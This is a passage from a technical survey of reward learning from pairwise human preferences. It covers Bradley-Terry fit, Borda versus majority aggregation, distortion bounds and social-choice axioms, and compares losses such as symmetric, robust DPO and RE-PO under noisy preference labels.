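for every compared pair. Equivalently, the odds must multiply to 1 around every closed loop of comparisons. In the cycle they multiply to 3.375. If a dataset contains no loops, some Bradley-Terry model always fits it, however odd the raters' views on the missing pairs. When every pair is present, checking triangles is enough. The same holds for majority cycles without ties, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves: any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

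Passing the test does not show that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who attend to some features of a response and otherwise rely on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default behaves like a score, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, even where the default outweighs the quality difference and reverses the preference. The test is also hard to run on real data, where most pairs have only one label and most responses appear in only one pair.

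### Margin and connectivity

Two properties of the data determine how quickly training approaches the closest scores, according to Pukdee and colleagues. A larger margin between two true scores leaves more room for error before the order flips. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data reveal differences that matter in the evaluation. For a class $\mathcal H$ of score functions and an evaluation distribution $Q$ over responses, it is

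$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

If the data contain only comparisons of $a$ with $b$ and of $c$ with $d$, adding 10 to the scores of $c$ and $d$ changes no prediction on those pairs, so $\lambda=0$ and the data contain no information about how $a$ compares with $c$. When the class contains the true score, the bound on the squared error of the margins is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

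To check these ideas on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear rewards on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They evaluated all four on UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
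| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity may explain why it yields higher accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins. But PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of similarity between training and test data. The test labels came from a reward model that scores each response, so the experiment doesn't measure how the rewards handle preferences that scores can't represent.

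### When the majority's favorite comes second

If all pairs are equally common, minimizing either the logistic or the squared loss ranks responses by Borda score, whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the logistic result for raters whose choices depend on anything missing from the reward model's input, such as who they are or which instructions they received.

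Borda order and majority order can differ. Suppose that $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.55 each, and $b$ beats $c$ with probability 0.95. A majority prefers $a$ to each of the others, but the Borda scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.533, 0.633 and 0.333, with a draw against itself counted as half a win. With $c$ fixed at zero, the losses give these scores:

| Loss | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Ranked first |
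|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 | $b$ |
| Squared | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | $b$ |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | $a$ and $b$ tied |
| Ramp (one solution) | 2 | 1 | 0 | $a$ |

The curl is 2.94, more than twice that of the 0.6 cycle, although these preferences are transitive. A large curl shows that the log-odds are not additive, but it does not imply that majority preferences form a cycle.

The hinge loss gives $a$ and $b$ the same score because the pair $b$-$c$ keeps $b$'s score at 1. Raising $a$'s score above 1 would lower the loss on $a$-$b$ by 0.1 per unit but raise it on $a$-$c$ by 0.45.

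Like the ramp loss, the sigmoid loss ranks $a$ first, and it also corresponds to a voting rule. Suppose we draw a random ranking by choosing the top response with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, then choosing each next response the same way from those that remain. This ranking places $y$ above $y'$ with probability $\sigma(s(y)-s(y'))$, so the expected sigmoid loss is the expected share of labels that the ranking contradicts. No random ranking contradicts a smaller expected share of labels than the best fixed ranking, and scores in the order of that fixed ranking approach its share as the gaps between them widen. The infimum of the expected sigmoid loss is therefore the share of labels contradicted by the Kemeny ranking, which is the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels.

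### Is it a mistake to rank $b$ first?

The order $b$, $a$, $c$ is worse than $a$, $b$, $c$ by the 0-1 ranking loss, because it agrees with 65% of labels on distinct pairs rather than 68.3%. It is still the intended answer for IPO, whose objective is a high average win rate.

These numbers could come from a population in which 55% of raters rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, 40% rank them $b$, $c$, $a$, and 5% rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. The case for $b$ is that nobody ranks it last, while 45% rank $a$ last. If the majority likes $b$ almost as much as $a$ and the rest strongly prefer $b$, choosing $b$ makes raters much happier on average. If the majority loves $a$ and the rest hardly care, $a$ is better. The rankings are the same in both situations, so comparisons from these raters cannot show which response is better.

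Borda also rewards strategic answers. If the 55% claim to prefer $c$ to $b$, the Borda score of $b$ drops to 0.45, and $a$ wins with 0.533. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, but every non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner from three or more attainable options creates it in some situation.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can be for the average user. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between $y$ and $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $k$ controls how reliably people choose what they like. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

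$$D_k=\frac k2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

The proof uses a small minority with utility 1 for one response and 0 for the rest, and a majority with a tiny utility for every response except that one. With the right group sizes, each response in every pair is preferred half the time, yet the minority's favorite has $D_k$ times the average utility of the others. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out, so a strong preference affects the vote less than in proportion to its strength.

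Without a KL constraint, logistic training followed by reward maximization chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most $D_k^2$. For $k=5$, where a user with a utility gap of 1 chooses correctly 99.3% of the time, $D_k$ is 2.5 and $D_k^2$ is 6.4. This bound gives some support to Borda, whose distortion is unbounded in classical voting theory, where choices are assumed to be deterministic.

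The KL constraint removes this protection. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response $c$ that the reference policy almost never writes. The constraint in practice limits the policy to choosing between $a$ and $b$, but their learned rewards mainly reflect how each does against $c$. A tiny minority that strongly prefers $b$ can give it the higher reward, even though the average utility of $a$ is larger by a factor that grows exponentially in $k$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. If the two responses in a pair come from a joint distribution instead of independent draws, the distortion has no bound even for a fixed $k$. These are worst cases, and it is not known whether the exponential growth can occur when comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

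### Asking less of the aggregate

Average utility is a demanding standard because comparisons reveal little about it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, often uses weaker standards. Pareto optimality requires the learned reward to score one response above another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some available ranking does. When all pairs are compared equally often and scores are unrestricted, the Borda order satisfies the Pareto condition, but it violates majority consistency in the example above.

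Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that even the Pareto condition can fail when rewards are linear functions of fixed features, although each rater's own preferences are linear too. Their theorem covers the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, as well as the squared loss, which meets its condition for strictly convex losses. They argue that maximum likelihood suits raters who make noisy estimates of one truth, and that people with different values need a rule chosen for its fairness. The rule they propose satisfies both conditions but does not come from minimizing a loss over comparisons.

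*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of the failure. A single rater scores responses with weights $v=(0.5,1)$, and three responses have feature vectors $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.01,0.01)$. The rater therefore prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. If the learned weights must have length 1, the two comparisons with $a$ dominate the loss because their feature differences are long. They push the weights almost to $(1,0)$, which ranks $b$ above $c$. With several raters, disagreement can limit the length of the weights without an explicit constraint.

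Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto condition can also fail for more expressive rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of any fixed width from two upward, with suitable bounds on the parameters. Changing the data helps more, as they prove that the condition holds for linear rewards if feature differences have equal length and point in all directions equally often, provided that at least two raters differ. Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, but they doubt that it is desirable. If two groups want different directions, it requires the reward to jump from one group's direction to the other's as a group's share passes 50%, when a compromise may be better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical approach, an algorithm that produces fewer violations of both conditions than a linear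 Bradley-Terry fit.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features can make aggregation harder. They split the excess logistic risk exactly into two terms. The embedding loss arises when features treat different responses alike, and the agreement cost arises when features tell the responses apart but no scores can fit the preferences. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. Features that merge $y_1$ and $y_3$ remove the cycle, so there is no agreement cost. Features that separate all three have no embedding loss, but the cycle then creates an agreement cost.

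The split is correct, but it is not a reason to prefer coarse features. In this example, coarse features hide a disagreement from the reward model, but the best total excess risk is 0.038 with coarse or fine features. If finer features contain all the information in coarser ones, the model can still produce every score it could before, so the lowest attainable total cannot rise. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the features are nested and each group of merged responses can take any score, this must reflect imperfect fitting or estimation, since adding dimensions would never raise the total under an exact fit.

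### Predicting pairs without scores

The other option is to replace individual scores with a pair model, which takes both responses as input and outputs a preference. Its output for A over C need not equal the sum of its outputs for A over B and B over C, so the calibration guarantee for unrestricted functions applies again. With enough capacity and data, minimizing any calibrated loss recovers the majority preference for every pair, including all three pairs in a cycle.

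Comparing $K$ responses with a pairwise preference model takes on the order of $K^2$ evaluations, while a reward model needs $K$. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces this to $K$ by computing one vector $v(y)$ per response and predicting the log-odds that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ as $v(y)^\top W\,v(y')$. The matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top=-W$, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the log-odds.

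In two dimensions, these vectors can't represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle. Each response beats exactly those that lie within a half-turn of it on one side, so any three responses it beats lie within the same half-turn, where their angles put them in order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions make this possible, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still a cycle for which no response can beat every member. They therefore add an ordinary score difference to the vector term, much like the split into $\Delta_{s^*}$ and a remainder in Theorem 9. They report a small gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, though a benchmark built around correct answers may contain few cycles.

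A pair model also needs a new training target, since there is no reward to maximize. In Nash learning from human feedback, the target is a policy that wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy's distortion is at most $D_k$, with or without a KL constraint and however pairs are sampled, as long as every pair appears. In the 0.6 cycle without a constraint, the policy outputs each response a third of the time.

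In the example where $a$ narrowly beats both others, the unconstrained Nash policy always outputs $a$. If support for $a$ against $b$ fell from 55% to 45%, the policy would switch entirely to $b$, while the Borda scores would barely change. A KL penalty makes this switch more gradual.

Without scores, the formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ no longer gives the target policy directly, so the simple derivation of DPO does not apply. Training has to solve a game instead, often by sampling responses and comparing them as the policy changes. There is also no score that measures how good a response is by itself. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that pairwise classification with randomized sorting can handle cycles too, but that such methods "effectively abandon the reward modeling paradigm".

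## Which losses keep the right ranking when preference labels are wrong?

Raters misread, misclick and get tired, so some labels are the opposite of what the rater would have chosen with more care. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent, although some of that inconsistency is probably honest disagreement.

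The simplest model of such errors flips each label independently with probability $\varepsilon<1/2$. A pair with preference probability $\eta$ then produces labels with probability

$$\tilde\eta=(1-\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon(1-\eta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2\tilde\eta-1=(1-2\varepsilon)(2\eta-1).$$

Symmetric label noise at a rate $\varepsilon<1/2$ doesn't change the sign of $2\eta-1$. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that every calibrated loss therefore gets the order right if the model can output any number for each pair. But the noise shrinks the log-odds, and shrinks large ones more. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, Bradley-Terry gaps of 1, 2 and 3 become log-odds of 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 2 should have twice the log-odds of a gap of 1, which would be 1.55 rather than 1.42. The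 noisy preferences therefore no longer follow Bradley-Terry, and the logistic loss can't recover the true rewards.

The logistic loss can also rank responses wrongly when labels are flipped. Consider again the four responses with rewards $a=2.1$, $b=2$, $c=1$ and $d=0$, where the data compare only $a$ with $d$, $b$ with $c$, and $c$ with $d$. With clean labels, the logistic loss found the true rewards. With 10% of labels flipped ($\varepsilon=0.1$), it gives $a$ a score of 1.47 and $b$ a score of $0.78+0.78\approx1.55$, which reverses their order. A flip rate of about 4% is enough to reverse them. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the order stays wrong even after adding the three missing pairs at a tenth of the frequency of the others, with scores of 1.50 for $a$ and 1.51 for $b$.

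When both responses are drawn from the same distribution, random label flips do not change the ranking under either the logistic or the squared loss. Both losses rank responses by their Borda scores, and flipping labels with probability $\varepsilon$ changes each score $B$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon$, which keeps the scores in the same order.

With the squared loss, random flips also leave the ranking unchanged if multiplying any score function in the model class by a positive constant gives another function in the class. The flips multiply the best output on every pair, $2\eta-1$, by the same factor $1-2\varepsilon$, so the whole minimizer shrinks by that factor. Any ranking mistakes the loss makes on clean data remain. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) introduced this result for ordinary classification. For IPO, random flips act like a larger $\beta$, and training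 with $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$ undoes their effect.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses are unaffected by random flips in any model class. A loss is symmetric if, for some constant $K$ and every $z$,

$$\phi(z)+\phi(-z)=K.$$

The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{m})$ and the ramp loss $\max(0,\min(1,\tfrac{1-m}{2}))$ are symmetric with $K=1$. Let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. A flip changes it to $-m$, so the expected loss on noisy labels is

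$$\tilde R_\phi=\mathbb E\big[(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)+\varepsilon\,\phi(-m)\big]=\mathbb E\big[(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)+\varepsilon\,(K-\phi(m))\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)R_\phi+\varepsilon K.\ \blacksquare$$

With a symmetric loss, the noisy risk is the clean risk, rescaled and shifted. The better of two models on clean labels is therefore also better on noisy ones, and the minimizer is the same for any class of models. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, used symmetry to prove that the sigmoid and ramp losses tolerate uniform noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved a converse: if a loss ranks all models, including randomized ones, the same way before and after noise at every rate below 1/2, it must be symmetric. The squared loss doesn't contradict this result, because it preserves the minimizer only up to scale.

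A symmetric loss cannot be both convex and bounded below unless it is constant, and therefore useless. If $\phi$ is convex, so is $\phi(-z)$. Symmetry means that $\phi(-z)$ equals $K-\phi(z)$, which is convex only if $\phi$ is concave. A function that is both convex and concave is a straight line, and a sloped line has no lower bound.

Van Rooyen and colleagues gave up the lower bound by removing the flat part of the hinge loss, which leaves the unhinged loss, $1-m$. It is calibrated for outputs limited to an interval $[-B,B]$, but it works badly when each response gets one score. The expected loss is linear in every score, so minimizing it pushes each score to the upper limit if the response wins more comparisons than it loses and to the lower limit otherwise. This leaves two groups of tied responses instead of a ranking.

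The ramp loss gives up convexity. It is half the hinge loss, capped at 1:

$$\tfrac12\max(0,1-m)-\tfrac12\max(0,-1-m).$$

The second term cancels the hinge's growth below a margin of −1. Between −1 and 1 the hinge is symmetric, with $K=2$, so it loses its robustness only when margins fall outside that interval. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, used this fact to design the barrier hinge, a convex loss that is a straight line over a chosen interval and rises steeply on both sides to keep outputs inside it.

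A bounded loss does not necessarily keep the right ranking when labels are wrong. The Savage loss is bounded, and its slope nearly vanishes on badly misordered examples, but it isn't symmetric. In one experiment, Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on a spam dataset in which 65% of the examples labeled positive and 45% of those labeled negative were really positive. The AUC was 90.9% for the unhinged loss, 86.8% for the barrier hinge and 86.0% for the sigmoid loss, but 80.1% for Savage and 79.2% for logistic.

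### Symmetric Preference Optimization

Nishimori and colleagues brought these losses to preference optimization. Their method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), puts the sigmoid or ramp loss in place of DPO's logistic loss and minimizes

$$\mathbb E\left[\phi\left(\tilde\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\right)\right],$$

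where $\tilde\ell$ is the noisy label, $+1$ or $-1$. It needs no estimate of $\varepsilon$. With unrestricted scores and transitive majorities, both losses rank every pair correctly at their global optimum, and by the identity above random flips leave that optimum alone.

Their first experiment flips some of the preference labels in the handwritten-digit task. They trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the network identified the larger digit, averaged over five runs.

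| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 0.2 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 0.3 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 0.4 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

With clean labels, the unhinged loss reaches 77.7% accuracy, almost exactly what a model would get by giving digits 5 to 9 the same high score and digits 0 to 4 the same low score. That model would rank 25 of the 45 possible pairs of digits correctly and tie the other 20, and breaking those ties at random would give an expected accuracy of 77.8%.

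The ramp and sigmoid losses clearly do best here, but they also get worse with noise, which is consistent with the theorem because it assumes unlimited data. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, the difference in risk between a good and a bad model is only a fifth of what it is with correct labels, so distinguishing them takes roughly 25 times as many labels. The logistic loss's ideal minimizer can't explain its collapse, because random pairing nearly preserves the Borda order. More likely, the network memorized wrong labels over 100 epochs, which the logistic loss encourages because it keeps growing on misordered pairs.

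The language-model experiment repeated the one-epoch Llama 3.2 runs with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped. The baselines included two corrected versions of DPO, conservative and robust, and the loss from Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), a 2024 method by Liang and colleagues. ROPO's loss adds the logistic and sigmoid losses, here with 14 times as much weight on the sigmoid. These are the win rates in percent at the two extremes:

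| Loss | Anthropic HH, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.4$ | UltraFeedback, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did best at $\varepsilon=0.4$ on both datasets, but it already had about half of its lead over DPO before any labels were flipped. On Anthropic HH, the ramp loss fell further than DPO. Each average is over ten seeds that varied only the sampling of responses, so the spread doesn't include differences between training runs.

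DPO lost surprisingly little with 40% of its labels flipped. This may be partly because every differentiable loss behaves like a symmetric one at the start of training. At a margin of zero, the expected slope on noisy labels is $(1-\varepsilon)\phi'(0)-\varepsilon\phi'(0)=(1-2\varepsilon)\phi'(0)$, which is the clean slope times a constant. The losses begin to behave differently only as margins grow, and margins may not grow much in one epoch at $\beta=0.1$.

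### Does one-sided noise reduce to symmetric noise?

SymPO's guarantee is supposed to cover more than labels flipped at a uniform rate. Nishimori and colleagues let the flip rate depend on the true label. It is $\varepsilon_+$ when the first response really won and $\varepsilon_-$ when the second did, with both rates below 1/2. Their Lemma 1 states that if an output changes sign when the responses are swapped, its risk under this noise equals its risk under symmetric noise at the average rate $p\,\varepsilon_++(1-p)\,\varepsilon_-$, where $p$ is the share of pairs that the first response won.

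One pair is enough to check this. Let $\eta=0.4$, $\varepsilon_+=0$ and $\varepsilon_-=0.5$, and let $y_1$ always be in first position. Then

$$\tilde\eta=0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7.$$

The lemma's average rate is $0.4\times0+0.6\times0.5=0.3$, and symmetric noise at that rate would give $0.4\times0.4+0.3=0.46$, which puts $y_1$ behind. The actual noise gives $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$, which puts $y_1$ ahead, so the two risks and their minimizers differ. The lemma requires rates below 0.5, but $\varepsilon_-=0.49$ gives 0.694 and the same reversal. No loss can recover the right order from these labels, because a clean pair with $\eta=0.7$ would produce the same label distribution.

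The proof in the appendix randomly swaps the two responses in each pair after labeling, and correctly shows that the flip rates for $+1$ and $-1$ are then equal on average. But the swap moves each error along with its response. In the example, wins of $y_2$ are still flipped half the time and wins of $y_1$ are never flipped, regardless of the order of the responses. The theorem on symmetric losses requires that, for each pair, the flip rate be the same whichever response won.

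The order of the two responses therefore has to be randomized before the rater sees them. Suppose the rater favors whichever response appears first. If $y_1$ appears first half the time, it wins 70% of the labels in that order and $0.4\times0.5=20\%$ in the other, for an average of 45%. Symmetric noise at rate $(\varepsilon_++\varepsilon_-)/2=0.25$ gives the same 45%, and this equivalence holds for any $\eta$ and any two noise rates.

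Randomizing the display order does not remove a bias that depends on the response itself. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their noise model with such a bias, in a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. The flip rate of 1 in this example is also outside the lemma's range. Their experiments inject only symmetric noise, so they don't test the claim.

The problem is milder when some pairs are harder to label than others, a case Nishimori and colleagues leave to future work. If the flip rate $\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2)$ varies across pairs but doesn't depend on which response won, minimizing a symmetric loss on the noisy labels is equivalent to minimizing the clean risk with each pair weighted by $1-2\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2)$. This reweighting is harmless if one score function attains the optimum on every pair, as with the ramp loss when scores are unrestricted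 and majorities are transitive. Otherwise the minimizer can change, and *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* gives an example with linear classifiers where it does, even with the 0-1 loss.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) bounds the clean risk of a model trained on noisy labels with a nonnegative symmetric loss. If the lowest clean risk is $\rho$ and no flip rate exceeds $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the model's clean risk is at most $\rho/(1-2\varepsilon_{\max})$. This is useful when $\rho$ is close to zero, but raters disagree too much for $\rho$ to be that small. If every pair splits 70 to 30, the sigmoid loss can't get below 0.3. With $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.2$, the bound is then 0.5, which a model that scores all responses equally also achieves.

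### Correcting the logistic loss

The alternative is to keep the logistic loss and subtract the effect of the noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss $\hat\phi$ whose average over random flips equals the clean loss $\phi$. For a margin $m$ and its negative, this requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat\phi(m)+\varepsilon\hat\phi(-m)=\phi(m),\qquad(1-\varepsilon)\hat\phi(-m)+\varepsilon\hat\phi(m)=\phi(-m).$$

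Multiplying the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat\phi(-m)$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$,

$$\hat\phi(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)-\varepsilon\phi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This works for any loss. For a symmetric one, $\hat\phi$ is just $\phi$ rescaled and shifted, which is another way to see why such losses need no correction. For the logistic loss $\phi(-m)=\phi(m)+m$, so robust DPO minimizes

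$$\hat\phi(m)=\phi(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Robust DPO corrects for wrong labels by adding a linear term to the DPO loss that favors large margins. The loss stays convex but has no lower bound. For every model, its expected value on noisy data equals the DPO risk on clean data. With unlimited data and the right noise rate $\varepsilon$, robust DPO therefore recovers whatever DPO would have recovered from clean labels, including Bradley-Terry rewards and the KL-regularized optimal policy.

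Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels instead. It minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)\phi(m)+\varepsilon\phi(-m)=\phi(m)+\varepsilon m$, where the linear term has the opposite sign. In effect, this adds a second round of noise, which guards against overconfidence but moves the scores further from their true values. The table gives the output that minimizes the expected loss on a single pair when the real flip rate is 0.1.

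| Loss | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.61 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.22 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 1.44 | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Ramp | any output $\ge1$ | any output $\ge1$ | any output $\ge1$ |
| Sigmoid | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |

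Guessing too low a flip rate only partly corrects the gaps. Guessing too high is worse, because the correction then requires preference probabilities above 1 and the margin grows without limit. The labels alone may not be enough to determine the true flip rate $\varepsilon$. If raters split 90 to 10 on a pair and a tenth of the labels are flipped, the result looks the same as a clean pair with an 82 to 18 split. Telling the two apart requires a further assumption, such as Bradley-Terry. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ on held-out data.

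They also show that for log-linear policies with good coverage, the error in the parameters grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 25 times at $\varepsilon=0.4$. The theorem assumes bounded parameters. Without a bound, a model that can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones, would drive the loss to minus infinity.

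In the main experiment on robust DPO, GPT-2 large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of labels flipped. After 1,000 steps on these labels, the mean reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Before the flips, the review with the higher reward was always preferred, so the experiment tests whether a method finds the right order, not whether it recovers finite reward gaps. On Anthropic's dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown, $\varepsilon=0.1$ worked best. The win rate of a Llama 2 7B model rose by 51.2% over its starting point with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with conservative DPO.

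Nishimori and colleagues found no such advantage, although they gave robust DPO the true flip rate. Their appendix prints the robust DPO loss with a plus sign where the original has a minus, which makes it the conservative DPO loss times a constant. The plus sign may be a misprint, since the formula for conservative DPO beside it has its two weights swapped. But if the code matches the printed formula, the comparison did not include robust DPO.

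### Estimating who is wrong

A different correction puts the flips into the likelihood and minimizes $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)\big]$. This loss has the right minimizer, because the bracket must equal $\tilde\eta$ there, which happens when $\sigma(m)=\eta$. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless reject it as biased, because its average over flips isn't the DPO loss. The loss is bounded on both sides and not convex.

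RE-PO, a method by Cao and colleagues, builds on the same likelihood and estimates the error rates during training. Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\rho_k$, the probability that a label from $k$ is correct. The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current model and reliabilities to compute the probability $w$ that each label is correct. Then it trains the model on a mixture of each label (weight $w$) and its opposite (weight $1-w$), and sets $\rho_k$ to the average $w$ of annotator $k$'s labels. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model already predicts clean preferences perfectly, but this assumption removes much of the difficulty. With Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points over the standard versions of DPO, IPO and two other methods.

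To apply RE-PO to any loss, Cao and colleagues define the preference probability as $\sigma(\phi(-m)-\phi(m))$. For the logistic loss this is $\sigma(m)$, as it should be. For the squared loss it is $\sigma(4m)$, so "robust IPO" is a logistic method with a different $\beta$ and no longer has IPO's finite target. They acknowledge that the objective can change for such losses.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) starts from robust statistics instead of symmetry. Its method, Hölder-DPO, is designed so that a flipped pair's influence on the trained model vanishes as the pair becomes more extreme. DPO and Dr. DPO, an earlier robust variant, lack this property. In DPO's case, this is because the loss's slope approaches −1 on badly misordered pairs. A vanishing slope limits the damage from a few outliers, but it doesn't guarantee the same ranking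 of models on noisy and clean labels. The Savage loss, for example, has a vanishing slope but doesn't preserve the ranking.

In classification, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) draws on asymmetric losses, a wider family that includes symmetric losses and also tolerates label noise as long as clean labels dominate.

None of this protects against someone who chooses which labels to flip. An attacker can concentrate on a few pairs and reverse their majorities, which gives $2\tilde\eta-1$ the wrong sign, and a calibrated loss then learns the wrong ranking for those pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) therefore change the data instead of the loss in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. For log-linear policies, flipping a pair's label shifts its DPO gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses'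 feature vectors, whatever the current parameters. If an attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, the method drops the $K$ pairs with the largest such difference, whether or not they were flipped. This limits the attack but also discards good data, and it helps most when the attacker targets those pairs.

### What symmetric losses give up

Symmetric losses can do without $\varepsilon$ because they ignore the information that noise distorts. Substituting $\phi(-u)=K-\phi(u)$ into the conditional risk gives

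$$C_\eta(u)=(2\eta-1)\,\phi(u)+(1-\eta)K.$$

For every $\eta>1/2$, the best output is where $\phi$ is lowest, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 has the same optimum as one that splits 99 to 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove this for all calibrated symmetric losses, which means none of them can recover preference probabilities or reward gaps.

For a policy, this means that the optimum determines the order of the responses but does not reliably determine how far to move from the reference. With three responses in a clear majority order, scores of 2, 1 and 0 minimize the ramp loss, and so do scores of 200, 100 and 0. At $\beta=1$ and with a uniform reference, the first set gives the best response a probability of 0.67 and the second gives it a probability of nearly 1. Which set training reaches depends on the starting point, the learning rate and when training stops. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective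 of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that the optimum can also be hard to find, because the bounded symmetric losses are not convex.

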